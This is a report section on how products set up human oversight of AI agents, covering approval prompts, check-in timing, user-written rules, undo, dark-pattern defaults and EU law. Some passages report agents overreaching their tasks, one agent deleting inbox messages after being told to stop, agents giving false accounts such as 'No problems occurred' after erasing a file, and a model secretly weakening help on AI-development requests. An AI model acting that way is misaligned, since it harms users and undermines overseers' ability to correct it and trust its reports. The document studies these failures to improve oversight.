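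| Approval of a whole plan | Accepts, rejects or rewrites a list of steps | Usage data |
| Standing rules | Decides in advance what the agent may do | Controlled experiment: fewer mistakes caught |
| Active choice at set-up | Picks a setting when none is preselected | Experiments on other decisions |
| Undo and checkpoints | Reviews changes afterwards and reverses bad ones | Software tests |
| Prompts that state consequences | Reads what will change instead of a command | Survey data and research on browser warnings |
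| User's view first | Answers before seeing the AI's answer | Controlled experiments on AI advice: mixed results |
| Planted test errors | Deals with an occasional fake mistake | Argument, though researchers use them to measure attention |

### Asking about fewer actions

A product can limit approval requests to actions that are hard to undo or could do serious harm. Suppose the shop's agent takes 200 actions in a working day (an illustrative number).

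| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | 150 (looking up orders, saving draft replies) | 24 (putting large orders on hold) |
| Hard to undo | 20 (sending routine replies, refunding less than $20) | 6 (paying larger refunds, deleting customer accounts) |

The mistaken $180 refund for the kettle would be one of the six in the bottom right corner. At eight seconds per prompt, the pace in Yan's study of agent overreach, the settings compare as follows:

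| Setting | Prompts per day | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask always | 200 | 27 minutes |
| Ask by risk: hard to undo or high stakes | 50 | 7 minutes |
| Ask by risk: hard to undo and high stakes | 6 | 48 seconds |
| Never ask | 0 | None |

A company that promises to "ask about risky actions" could mean 50 prompts a day or six, and users would probably treat the prompts quite differently in each case.

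If 1% of the actions in each group are wrong, the agent makes 2,000 mistakes over 1,000 such days, and 60 of them are both serious and hard to undo. A worker who answers every prompt and catches 13.6% of mistakes, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, stops 272 mistakes, including about eight of the 60. A worker who answers only the six prompts a day for serious, hard-to-undo actions and catches 60% of the mistakes among them stops 36 of the 60 and none of the other 1,940.

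The jump from 13.6% to 60% rests on the assumption that people look harder when prompts are rarer. In Yan's short experiment, removing harmless prompts didn't make people look harder. Participants did spend about 12 seconds on each remaining prompt, compared with eight in the group that answered every prompt, but this may only be because the quick, easy decisions had been removed.

Asking less may be worthwhile even if people don't become more careful. If the worker's catch rate stayed at 13.6%, asking only about the six riskiest actions would stop the same eight serious mistakes with 194 fewer prompts a day. It would also let through the 264 smaller or reversible mistakes that the extra prompts would have stopped.

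This design fails when the software gets the risk wrong. Yan built a sorter that used a language model to classify 120 agent tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting things. In a simulation where the user had banned a whole category, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged there. A sorter with the same miss rate would let about eight of the 60 serious mistakes go ahead without a prompt. Small actions can also add up. Twenty refunds a day of just under $20 each come to nearly $400, and a system that assesses each one separately would never prompt the user about them. A daily spending limit would help.

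### Choosing when to stop

In long tasks, the timing of checks also matters. An early mistake can spoil all the later steps, but stopping after every step makes the agent barely worth using. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. In a small preliminary study, they saw that people who check an agent's work usually confirm whether the result is right, look for the first wrong step, correct it, and have the agent redo everything after it. Their model estimates how long each of these stages takes and how often each step fails, then schedules check-ins to minimise the total expected time.

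If each step succeeds 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten steps fails. At 99% per step, the chance is just under 10%. The model therefore places check-ins closer together where the agent is less reliable.

The researchers tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, photo editing and a cooking video game. Each person did all three tasks once with check-ins along the way and once with a single check at the end. Check-ins cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors, where check-ins cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle of a task and added 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

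This is good evidence that well-timed check-ins save work when agents fail often. In the experiment, six of every seven tasks contained an error. With a more reliable agent, people would spend most check-ins confirming that nothing was wrong. The main results are also about time, so they don't show whether people missed fewer errors.

Participants wanted few checks on shopping tasks because these seemed trivial, but the agents often failed at them. If a product lets users decide when to check, they may check the tasks that make them nervous rather than the ones where the agent makes mistakes.

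### What developers say they want

In surveys, many developers ask for agents to check in only at certain points. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. With so few people, the true share who prefer milestones could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters.

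In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers tended to want check-ins where they'd had trouble before. Of those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

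Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers give agents more freedom. Of 175 answers, 66% mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. One developer said they would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily "create a large, silent failure".

All of these are stated preferences, and people don't always act on them. Before supervising the agent, Yan's participants answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. In 56 cases, someone in the group that then wrote its own rules got a prompt about an action they had said "never" to, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 81% preferred check-ins to a single check at the end. That preference is a little more convincing because those people had just tried both.

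Assistants can also learn what people want from their clicks. Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent, Hedwig, that asks less often about actions like those the user has approved and more often about actions like those the user has refused. They tested it on 11 file changes with invented approval histories, and another AI model judged which changes needed a check-in. With a cautious developer's history, Hedwig asked about all four changes that needed a check-in and two that didn't. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about only two of the four. With a permissive history, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

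Hedwig's test had no human participants. Learning from approvals also carries a risk, because an agent that learns from a tired user's approvals would ask that user even less often. In the test, an approval rate of 90% or more counted as a preference for fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve about 97% of prompts, so most of them would presumably qualify, including those who click without reading.

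### Approving a plan

With plan approval, the user reviews the whole job once before it starts. For the kettle complaint, the plan might be to look up the order, refund $60 and send an apology. The user can see how the steps fit together and object to the approach before the agent has spent an hour on it. Plan approval suits the problems developers report most. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 54% said they step in because the agent has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach.

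The main evidence for plans is the 39% rejection rate in Claude Code, but that rate doesn't show how many bad plans users catch. A plan can also leave out the detail that matters, such as the amount of a refund.

The agent may not stick to the plan either. Fifty-one percent of the developers told Wu and colleagues that they step in because an agent has changed more than they asked. Of the 290 accident reports collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 56 involved an agent that didn't follow explicit instructions. In 28 of these, the model no longer had the instructions, which happens when software shortens a long session to make room. Plan approval therefore works better if separate software compares each action with the approved plan and asks the user again when they differ.

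### Rules that people write in advance

Standing rules let users decide once instead of answering the same kind of prompt repeatedly. They did worse than the alternatives in Yan's August 2026 experiment.

All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day, with 11 required actions and seven that went beyond the tasks. One group approved or refused every action. The second group answered only the ten prompts that a model passed on to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

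| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model filtered prompts (44) | Wrote own rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | At most 97.1% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The completion figure for the rules group is an upper limit, because "never" rules blocked 11 of the group's 385 required actions and participants may have refused others when asked. Yan describes completion as high in all three groups.

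After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, which could have biased the comparison. However, among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the gap between those who wrote rules and those who approved every action was larger, at 25 points.

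The "allow" and "never" rules did little harm. "Allow" rules let through only 15 overreaching actions, and "never" rules blocked 31. The problem was "ask", by far the most common choice. When prompted, people who had set rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action.

People who wrote a "never" rule got no prompts about those actions, so the prompts went to more permissive people. This could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Counting every overreaching action, including those blocked automatically, 60% went ahead in the rules group and 40% in the group without rules. People may have assumed that an agent working under their own rules was already within bounds. The experiment can't show whether they did, and it compared whole designs that differed in several ways.

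The rules didn't reliably save time either, though this might change with longer use. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and the remaining 31 seconds or so writing the rules. On a second day the rules would already exist, so if participants behaved the same way, they would spend roughly 45 seconds less than people who approve everything.

Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a company that judged these designs by asking users how much control they felt would have no reason to avoid the design that blocked the least overreach.

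A rule also has to be one the agent cannot break. Yan mentions an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. She had only given the model an instruction, which it could fail to follow. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule blocked the action whatever the assistant tried to do.

### Choosing a setting when none is preselected

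Yan's rules were also an active choice, because the set-up page had no option selected in advance. Active choice stops a company from deciding for people who never open the settings. In the organ-donation experiment, people who had to choose agreed to donate almost as often as those who were donors by default.

A good argument for letting users of coding agents choose how much autonomy the agents have is that no single default is likely to suit everyone. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2%.

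But people have to choose rules before they know what the agent will do. For private information, 23 of Yan's 35 participants picked "ask" and 10 picked "never", although "never" would have blocked every overreaching action in that category without affecting any required ones. "Ask" looked like a cautious compromise, and 16 people chose it for all four rules.

Yan suggests previewing the effects of each option at set-up, with examples of the actions that would trigger prompts again. A product could also start with a provisional setting and ask again after a week, when the user has seen some real requests. The experiment tested neither idea. It also had no group with a preselected option, so it can't show how much difference the active choice made.

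### Making mistakes reversible

An undo option changes when people need to check. If the shop held every refund for an hour before paying it, the support worker could review ten at once and cancel any that were wrong. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so the agent can examine the effect of a command and undo it. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, so the agent left them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed less input from the user, and the agents succeeded as often as they did without it (99%).

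This shows that the software can keep many mistakes reversible, but it is less certain that users will reverse them. The three mistakes the agent missed were the ones that looked like part of the job, and a tired person could easily accept them with everything else. Users who used to skim 50 separate prompts may also skim a single list of 50 changes.

People also have to notice the damage, often without the agent's help. In those of the 290 reports where the agent's reaction was clear, it carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%.

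Software cannot undo some kinds of harm. Secret leaks made up 17% of the damage in the reports, and a leaked password stays known to whoever saw it. Refunds, published posts and sent emails are similar. Undo is therefore most useful when combined with risk-based prompts, so that the software lets reversible actions go ahead and asks the user to confirm only the irreversible ones.

### Saying what an action will do

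A prompt that reads "Refund $180 for three items; the customer reported one broken item" lets the support worker compare the refund with the customer's report without looking up the details, which they would have to do if the prompt showed only the name of the refund operation.

Wu and colleagues recommend that agents preview what an action will change. They found that developers who inspect diffs check some risky actions more closely, which indirectly supports the recommendation. They leave for future studies whether previews improve decisions or only make people more confident. Yan's experiment can't show which, because all three groups saw the same plain-language descriptions.

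In 2015, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues published a redesign of Chrome's warning about insecure connections. They concluded that it had failed to help people understand the warning better, but the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. They attributed this rise to visual cues that promoted the safe option. Clearer wording may therefore have less effect than a prominent button, but a button that steers people towards "no" increases refusals without necessarily improving their judgement.

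A description also has to be true. If the agent writes it, the same misunderstanding can affect both the action and the explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report of an agent that output "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A system like YoloFS can avoid this by running the command on the separate copy and listing the files that changed. For a refund, the shop's payment software could supply the amount and the items directly.

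### Asking for the user's answer first

In the experiments on AI advice, making people answer first or wait reduced overreliance but also made them reject more good advice. Having people answer first may suit agents better when the answer is short and easy to compare. For example, the shop could ask the support worker to enter the refund amount before showing the agent's amount. If both amounts are $60, the payment goes ahead. If the worker enters $60 and the agent has prepared $180, the software shows the difference and has the worker choose the right amount.

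This takes a few seconds and produces a real check, because the worker can't complete it without reading the complaint. It wouldn't work for a long report or complicated code, where forming an independent answer means redoing most of the job. It would also be tiresome on every $5 refund. The evidence comes from questions about meals, X-rays and similar tasks, so the case for using it with agents still rests on analogy.

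### Planting mistakes on purpose

A product could occasionally show a fake dangerous request, record whether the user stops it, and make sure nothing happens if they don't. Anthropic did this once per session in its experiment, and Axon gives police departments the option of a similar test, which inserts absurd sentences into AI-written reports. A product that did this routinely could estimate how often its users catch dangerous requests in ordinary work.

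Measuring one worker's catch rate precisely would take many tests. If a worker gets one test a week and catches 30 of 50 in a year, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. A company could learn more by pooling results, since testing a hundred workers once each would give a team average accurate to within about ten points. That is enough to notice if a new setting had halved the catch rate.

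Tests may also make people more attentive by making problems less rare. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If 0.5% of an agent's prompts are dangerous, adding one fake for every 100 prompts would roughly triple the share that deserve a refusal, but only to about 1.5%, so the gain could be small. The risk-based version of the shop example has six prompts a day, so one fake a week would be about one prompt in 30.

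A realistic fake, such as a refund that is $120 too high, tests more than an absurd sentence, because the worker has to check the amount to catch it. But realistic fakes are harder to manage, since a worker who catches one may spend ten minutes investigating it, and one who misses it needs to be told immediately that it was a test. If managers use the tests to discipline people, employees may also resent them and put their effort into recognising fakes. An employer that wants to improve its defaults can avoid most of this by reporting only team averages.

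## When is a default a dark pattern?

A company can use what it knows about getting people to check an assistant's work to make them check less. It can put the review screen two clicks away, or turn on automatic approval by default without telling users. Such a design is a dark pattern if it steers people into choices they wouldn't make if they were informed and under no pressure. But a company may also show fewer prompts because users are tired of them, and the resulting interface can look identical.

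### What the definitions share

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) quotes his definition of dark patterns as "tricks" that make users do things they didn't mean to, such as buying something or signing up. Researchers have since proposed many other definitions. According to *A Juridicidade e a Regulamentação dos Dark Patterns* (2023), a Portuguese-language legal study, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues compared these definitions in 2021 and found that eight left out the designer's role and ten left out benefit or harm.

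Most accounts still return to a few features. The examples in the table are invented and use the shop's refund assistant.

| Feature | What it could look like in the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Hidden information | The request to pay a refund leaves out the amount |
| Unequal effort | One click approves every refund, while reviewing them takes three |
| Pressure | A countdown warns that the customer is waiting |
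| A preset choice that favours the company | "Pay refunds without asking" is already on |

Writers disagree about whether a dark pattern must be intentional. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. A classification of 65 types, quoted in *Dark Haptics* (2025), applies "regardless of the designer's intent". California's privacy law similarly covers interfaces with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

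*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) identifies dark patterns by comparing a feature with its standard version, which avoids the question of motive. In its definition, a dark pattern leaves out something the standard version does, and the difference benefits the company at the user's expense. This test works well for a shopping basket, which shoppers expect to hold only what they put in it. It is harder to apply to AI agents because there is no agreed standard for what a permission prompt or activity log should contain.

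For someone supervising an agent, a default's effect matters more than the designer's motive. If the interface leaves out a refund amount, the user lacks the same information whether the designer hid it or forgot it. Motive matters more for deciding whom to blame, and outsiders can rarely observe it.

### Evidence that these designs work

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on samples chosen to resemble the American adult population online. They told participants that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, which would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. A control group could accept or decline. A "mild" version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", already ticked, beside "Other options", and anyone who chose "Other options" had to say that they did not wish to protect their data. An "aggressive" version added more screens, with countdown timers,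 for people who kept refusing.

In a talk also called *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz (2022) reported acceptance rates of 11% in the control group, 26% with the mild version and 42% with the aggressive one. Counting people who quit the aggressive version partway as refusals lowers its rate to 37%.

The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one had no measurable effect on their mood. In a second experiment with 3,777 people, participants were in a better mood when the price appeared only in small grey print. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a design is fair.

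The second experiment also included a question with a confusing double negative. A third of the people who saw it accepted the plan, but only half of those knew they had. Dark patterns had more effect on people with less education. Acceptance rose from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no more than a high-school diploma, and from 17.8% to 22% among graduates.

Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie notice on a real German website. Some visitors saw a list of cookie categories with every box ticked, and others saw the same list with the optional boxes empty. Among visitors who accepted or declined everything, 83.55% of those shown ticked boxes accepted, compared with 0.16% of those shown empty optional boxes.

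This effect is far larger than the 27-point average for defaults in general. Most people apparently pressed the button to get rid of the notice, so the preset boxes became their answer. We can't infer much about what they wanted from either percentage. When the notice offered equally prominent "accept" and "decline" buttons, many people accepted.

Hiding the "reject" button also raises consent, though by less. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which 40 people browsed with software that inserted consent notices into the sites they visited. Removing "reject all" from the first page of the notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants stayed on the first page in 93.1% of their interactions.

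In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) ran a larger test with 563 American users. Moving "reject all" behind a settings button cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on websites that the researchers asked people to visit, and by 9.4 points in a week of ordinary browsing. Changing the colour or order of the buttons shifted acceptance by less than four points. For a permission prompt, this suggests that putting "review" behind an extra click would do more harm than colouring "approve" brightly, although nobody seems to have tested this effect on agents.

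Conversely, *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) reports that the rejection rate suddenly rose to about 20% when a company that supplies consent notices to websites added a "reject all" button in August 2022. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, but the result is consistent with the experiments.

### Why consent differs from checking

People use a cookie banner to state a preference, so a fair design records that preference accurately. With a permission prompt, they usually have to judge whether an action is right. For example, the support worker's preferences don't determine whether the customer with the cracked kettle should get $60 or $180.

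A product can be free of dark patterns and still have users who check very little. Equally prominent accept and refuse buttons can fix much of what is wrong with a cookie banner, but they do far less for a permission prompt. The testers in Anthropic's experiment presumably found it about as easy to refuse as to approve, and they still approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

An AI company's incentives also differ from those of a website that hides "reject" to get the visitor's data immediately. A company that discourages people from reviewing an agent's work gains less directly, and a public accident would hurt it too. It therefore has some reason to want a default that works, although the customer suffers most of the harm from any single mistake.

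### Unequal choices in permission settings

In his talk, Strahilevitz proposes a symmetry principle for regulators. If a company shows an "Are you sure?" message to people who decline something, it should also show one to people who accept. If it keeps asking people who turned a feature off to turn it on, it should just as often ask people who turned it on to consider turning it off.

Claude Code's "don't ask again" option lets users permanently allow a command with one click, while undoing that or forbidding the command takes longer. This imbalance is a flaw, but the button describes what it does, and there is no evidence that people find the resulting rule hard to remove. The worst flaw is probably that nothing reminds them the rule exists. A monthly list of active rules, each with a "remove" button, would be an easy way to fix this.

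The invitations to use auto mode are more one-sided. Anthropic's August announcement describes a one-time prompt inviting people to switch to auto mode, but no equivalent prompt inviting people to switch out of it. A single prompt is hardly nagging, but Claude Code's permission requests and plan approvals can also offer the switch to auto mode. A person using manual approval may therefore see the invitation many times a day, while a person in auto mode sees few prompts of any kind.

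Switching back from auto mode is easy for anyone who thinks of it. In the terminal, Shift+Tab changes the mode in either direction. That makes auto mode very different from a subscription that people can start online but must cancel by telephone.

Strahilevitz also allows companies to make an option harder to reach if few people would want it. Anthropic could argue that this covers manual approval, since most Claude Code users had at some point turned off at least some prompts. But the product kept offering them ways to reduce the prompts and none to increase them, so their choices can't show how many would pick auto mode from a neutral menu.

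An "approve all" button with a buried "review" link would be harder to defend. Suppose the shop's assistant collects 30 refunds and shows a large "Pay all" button, with the amounts two screens away. A worker in a hurry would probably pay them all, and the company could still say that a person had approved each one. Putting the amounts on the first screen would take little space and remove most of the problem.

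### The dispute over hidden file names

Anthropic's Claude Code used to list each file it read. Sawers (2026) reports in *Claude Code hid file-access data* that version 2.1.20, released in early 2026, replaced the list with a summary such as "Read 3 files" and moved the file names behind a keyboard shortcut. The blogger Yoshi complained that Anthropic was dumbing the product down, and another developer built a separate tool to show the missing details.

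File names let users notice with little effort that an agent has misunderstood. One executive wrote on Hacker News that an agent looking for "payment" code can easily end up in the wrong part of a large business system. They wanted to see the names for the first three seconds, confirm that the agent was in the right place and move on to other work. Another user had noticed Claude Code reading a file of login keys only because its name appeared on the screen. Someone replied that nobody should rely on spotting one line in a stream of output for security, which is true, but users have no chance of spotting a file name if the interface hides it.

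Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the same thread under the name bcherny. He said agents now work for much longer and produce more output than people can follow in a terminal window. Anthropic had used the new view internally for over a month, and he said most users preferred it, but he admitted that "we missed the mark for a subset of our users".

In response, Anthropic changed "verbose mode", which had shown almost everything, to show only the file names. The full detail remained available through the shortcut. This restored what most critics had asked for, but the name was misleading, and several people in the thread rejected the mode because they thought it still showed too much text. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. The change also affected people who had relied on the old verbose mode.

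The condensed view affected some people much more than others. Blind developers who use a screen reader hear the text line by line and can't glance over it. One screen reader user described a choice between "no information" and "all information". Cherny replied that the revised verbose mode was the same as the old normal view. If so, it met this need, but only for users who found out about it.

The new default hid information and required effort to get it back, but it didn't pressure users, and its benefit to Anthropic is unclear. One commenter suggested that the company wanted people to notice errors later and so waste tokens, which many customers pay for. Nobody produced evidence of this, and Anthropic explained the change publicly and revised it within weeks. The default seems bad for people who used the names to supervise the agent, but not manipulative. Cherny said most users preferred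 the new view, but that doesn't settle the matter, since people can like a cleaner screen without knowing what they have stopped noticing.

File names also disappeared from the coding tool Cursor at about the same time. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, Cursor's support staff treated this as a possible display fault and suggested turning off some add-ons. Cursor users lost much the same information as Claude Code users, apparently without anyone deciding to hide it.

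A clearer case of concealment came in June 2026. Anthropic had disclosed in a technical document that its Claude Fable 5 model would recognise requests about developing advanced AI models and give less effective help without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Claude Code users could bring back the file names by changing a setting, but someone who received a deliberately weakened answer had no setting to change and no sign in the answer that anything was wrong, so they couldn't know to check it more carefully.

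### The case for asking less

Many users want fewer prompts and less text, and a company that gives them this isn't manipulating them. Developers in several surveys and interviews complained about constant prompts, and some stopped reading them. A design that keeps prompting these users may protect the company more than the users.

After an accident, the company can point out that the user clicked "approve". Anthropic says that frequent prompts place "the review burden on users". That argument is right, although it suited Anthropic, which was about to remove the prompts. If people catch only a small share of dangerous commands, a prompt can shift responsibility to them without giving them much protection. Asking by default can then be the more manipulative design, especially if the prompt leaves out what the user needs to know.

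A default can also serve both the company and the user. Farronato and colleagues found that people shown a neutral banner accepted all cookies 61% of the time in ordinary browsing and 65% of the time on assigned websites. Many others closed the banner without choosing. The researchers estimated that the best banner for users would show every option clearly and treat closing it as acceptance. This banner would be worth about $0.60 more per user per week than the usual American one, which has the same default but hides the "reject" option.

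Everyone in the study behind that estimate had agreed to install software that monitored their browsing, so they may have cared less about privacy than most people. The estimate also leaves out any effect of one person's data on others. The default had a serious flaw in practice, since 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that closing a banner rejects cookies. Making clear what closing a banner does would add another $0.20 a week.

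Letting people choose their cookie settings once in the browser would be worth much more than any improvement to the banners, about $3.70 a week on top of the best banner, mainly because people would stop spending time on them. This supports asking users less often, but it applies less well to agents, because an agent may get the next refund wrong even after getting a hundred right, whereas a person's view of advertising cookies probably changes little from day to day.

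Convenience for most users doesn't justify hiding the alternative from the rest. In a reply on another dispute, Cherny said that Claude Code hides the model's written reasoning by default "since most people don't look at it", which also makes the product respond faster. That is a sensible reason to collapse the text, but some people may look only when an agent does something strange, and they need to know where to find it. Anthropic kept a setting that shows the reasoning again.

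### A test for manipulation

A company can test whether a default is manipulative with an experiment. It presets the same option for all new users but gives half of them a fairer screen, which explains in one sentence what the setting does and what could go wrong, and lets them switch with one click, both at the start and later. If many more people switch with the fairer screen, the original was keeping users on the default through missing information or extra effort. If the company also benefits when users keep the default, the default is manipulative.

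Suppose the shop's software pays refunds without asking by default, and 1,000 new workers see each version of the screen. On the original screen, 5% switch to approving refunds first, compared with 25% on the fairer one. The difference is 20 percentage points, give or take about three, so roughly one worker in five would have wanted to approve refunds but didn't because of how the original screen presented the choice.

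It is important that both groups see the same preset option. Some users keep a default even when it isn't manipulative, so comparing it with a screen that has no preset option would make almost every default look manipulative.

A default can pass this test and still be bad. The workers may understand the setting, find it easy to change and still keep it, while the shop keeps refunding $180 for $60 kettles. Planting mistakes to see whether workers catch them, or auditing refunds, would reveal that problem.

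| | About as many people leave with the fairer screen | Many more people leave with the fairer screen, and the company gains from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Few serious mistakes get through | Sound default | Manipulative, even if it does little harm |
| Many serious mistakes get through | Bad default | Manipulative and bad |

Some people won't read the extra sentence, so the company should also ask a sample of users what they think the product does. When Luguri and Strahilevitz asked people who had accepted the plan through the double negative, half didn't know they had accepted it. If half the shop's workers believe they still approve refunds over $100 when they don't, the default is misleading them even if nobody tries to change it.

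Outsiders usually can't run this experiment, but they can count the clicks needed to switch each way, read what the screen says and survey users. By those standards, Claude Code's auto mode looks more like an openly disclosed default that some people will disagree with than a dark pattern, because Anthropic announced it and users can leave it with one shortcut. The repeated invitations to switch in one direction are most worth testing.

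All of this can be judged without guessing what the designers intended. But if a company runs the test, sees that a clearer screen would lead many users to choose differently, and keeps the original, it is knowingly steering them. The default then also meets the definitions of a dark pattern that require intent.

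## What do laws and proposed standards require of defaults?

AI laws require certain systems to allow human oversight, but mostly leave the initial settings to the company. Privacy and consumer laws regulate initial settings and manipulative screens, but they were written for personal data, purchases and subscriptions. An agent that edits code or issues refunds for a shop falls largely outside both kinds of law. A European proposal from November 2026 would start to close this gap, but only for agents that make contracts for consumers.

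### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

- stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output (automation bias)
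- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The Act requires that people be able to do these things, but it doesn't require them to do so or prescribe a default. A system that waits for approval could comply, and so could one that acts alone while someone watches, provided that person can step in before any harm is done. For fast, irreversible actions, a company would probably find it hard to comply without asking for approval first, because the software could act before anyone had time to press a stop button.

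The duty on automation bias is vague, so a developer could try to meet it with a warning in the manual, a training course, or an interface that hides the AI's answer until the person has given their own. Warnings alone may achieve little. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review.

The closest thing to an ask-first rule in Article 14 covers software that identifies people from a distance, such as face recognition in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two trained people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). In practice they would probably catch fewer, because a lookalike that fools one person is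 likely to fool the other.

Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and regulators must presume that a company following an official European standard meets the requirements that standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1.

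The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties begin.

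### Why most assistants fall outside Article 14

Whether a stand-alone system is high-risk depends mainly on what its developer intends it for. The fields the Act lists include biometrics, education, employment, migration and access to essential services such as credit. They don't include writing software or answering customers' emails, so a general chatbot or coding agent is not normally high-risk, even if it could do serious damage by deleting a database.

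The same assistant can become high-risk when someone uses it for a different purpose. Article 14 doesn't apply if the shop from the kettle example uses its assistant only to draft replies and prepare refunds, but it probably does if the shop sets up the assistant to score its support workers' performance. In that case, the shop may also take on the legal duties of a developer because it changed the system's purpose.

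Classifying AI systems as high-risk by field of use, such as recruitment, makes sense for protecting people's rights, since a wrongly rejected job applicant may never learn what happened. But it is a poor way to decide which actions need a check. A high-risk recruitment system may mostly sort files, while a coding agent that isn't classified as high-risk could erase a company's records with one command.

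### Laws that set or forbid a default

The clearest legal model for a protective default is Article 25(2) of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each purpose. This limits how much they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. In September 2023, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default.

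Article 25(2) limits an AI agent's access to personal data. An agent handling the kettle complaint needs only one customer's order, so the shop would struggle to justify a default that gave the agent access to every customer's file. The article does not require anyone to approve the refund.

A private-profile default would also be hard to copy for approvals. A private profile, like automatic pension enrolment, works even for people who never think about it, but an ask-first default works only if users think about what they are approving.

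EU law restricts preset answers. In the 2019 *Planet49* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to cookies. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a shopper can reclaim an extra charge added through a pre-ticked box. Both rules require users to agree actively, though users can still do so without thinking.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses manipulation more directly. It bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that publishes its users' content, such as a social network or marketplace, so a coding agent on a developer's computer isn't one. The article also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's law on unfair commercial practices already covers.

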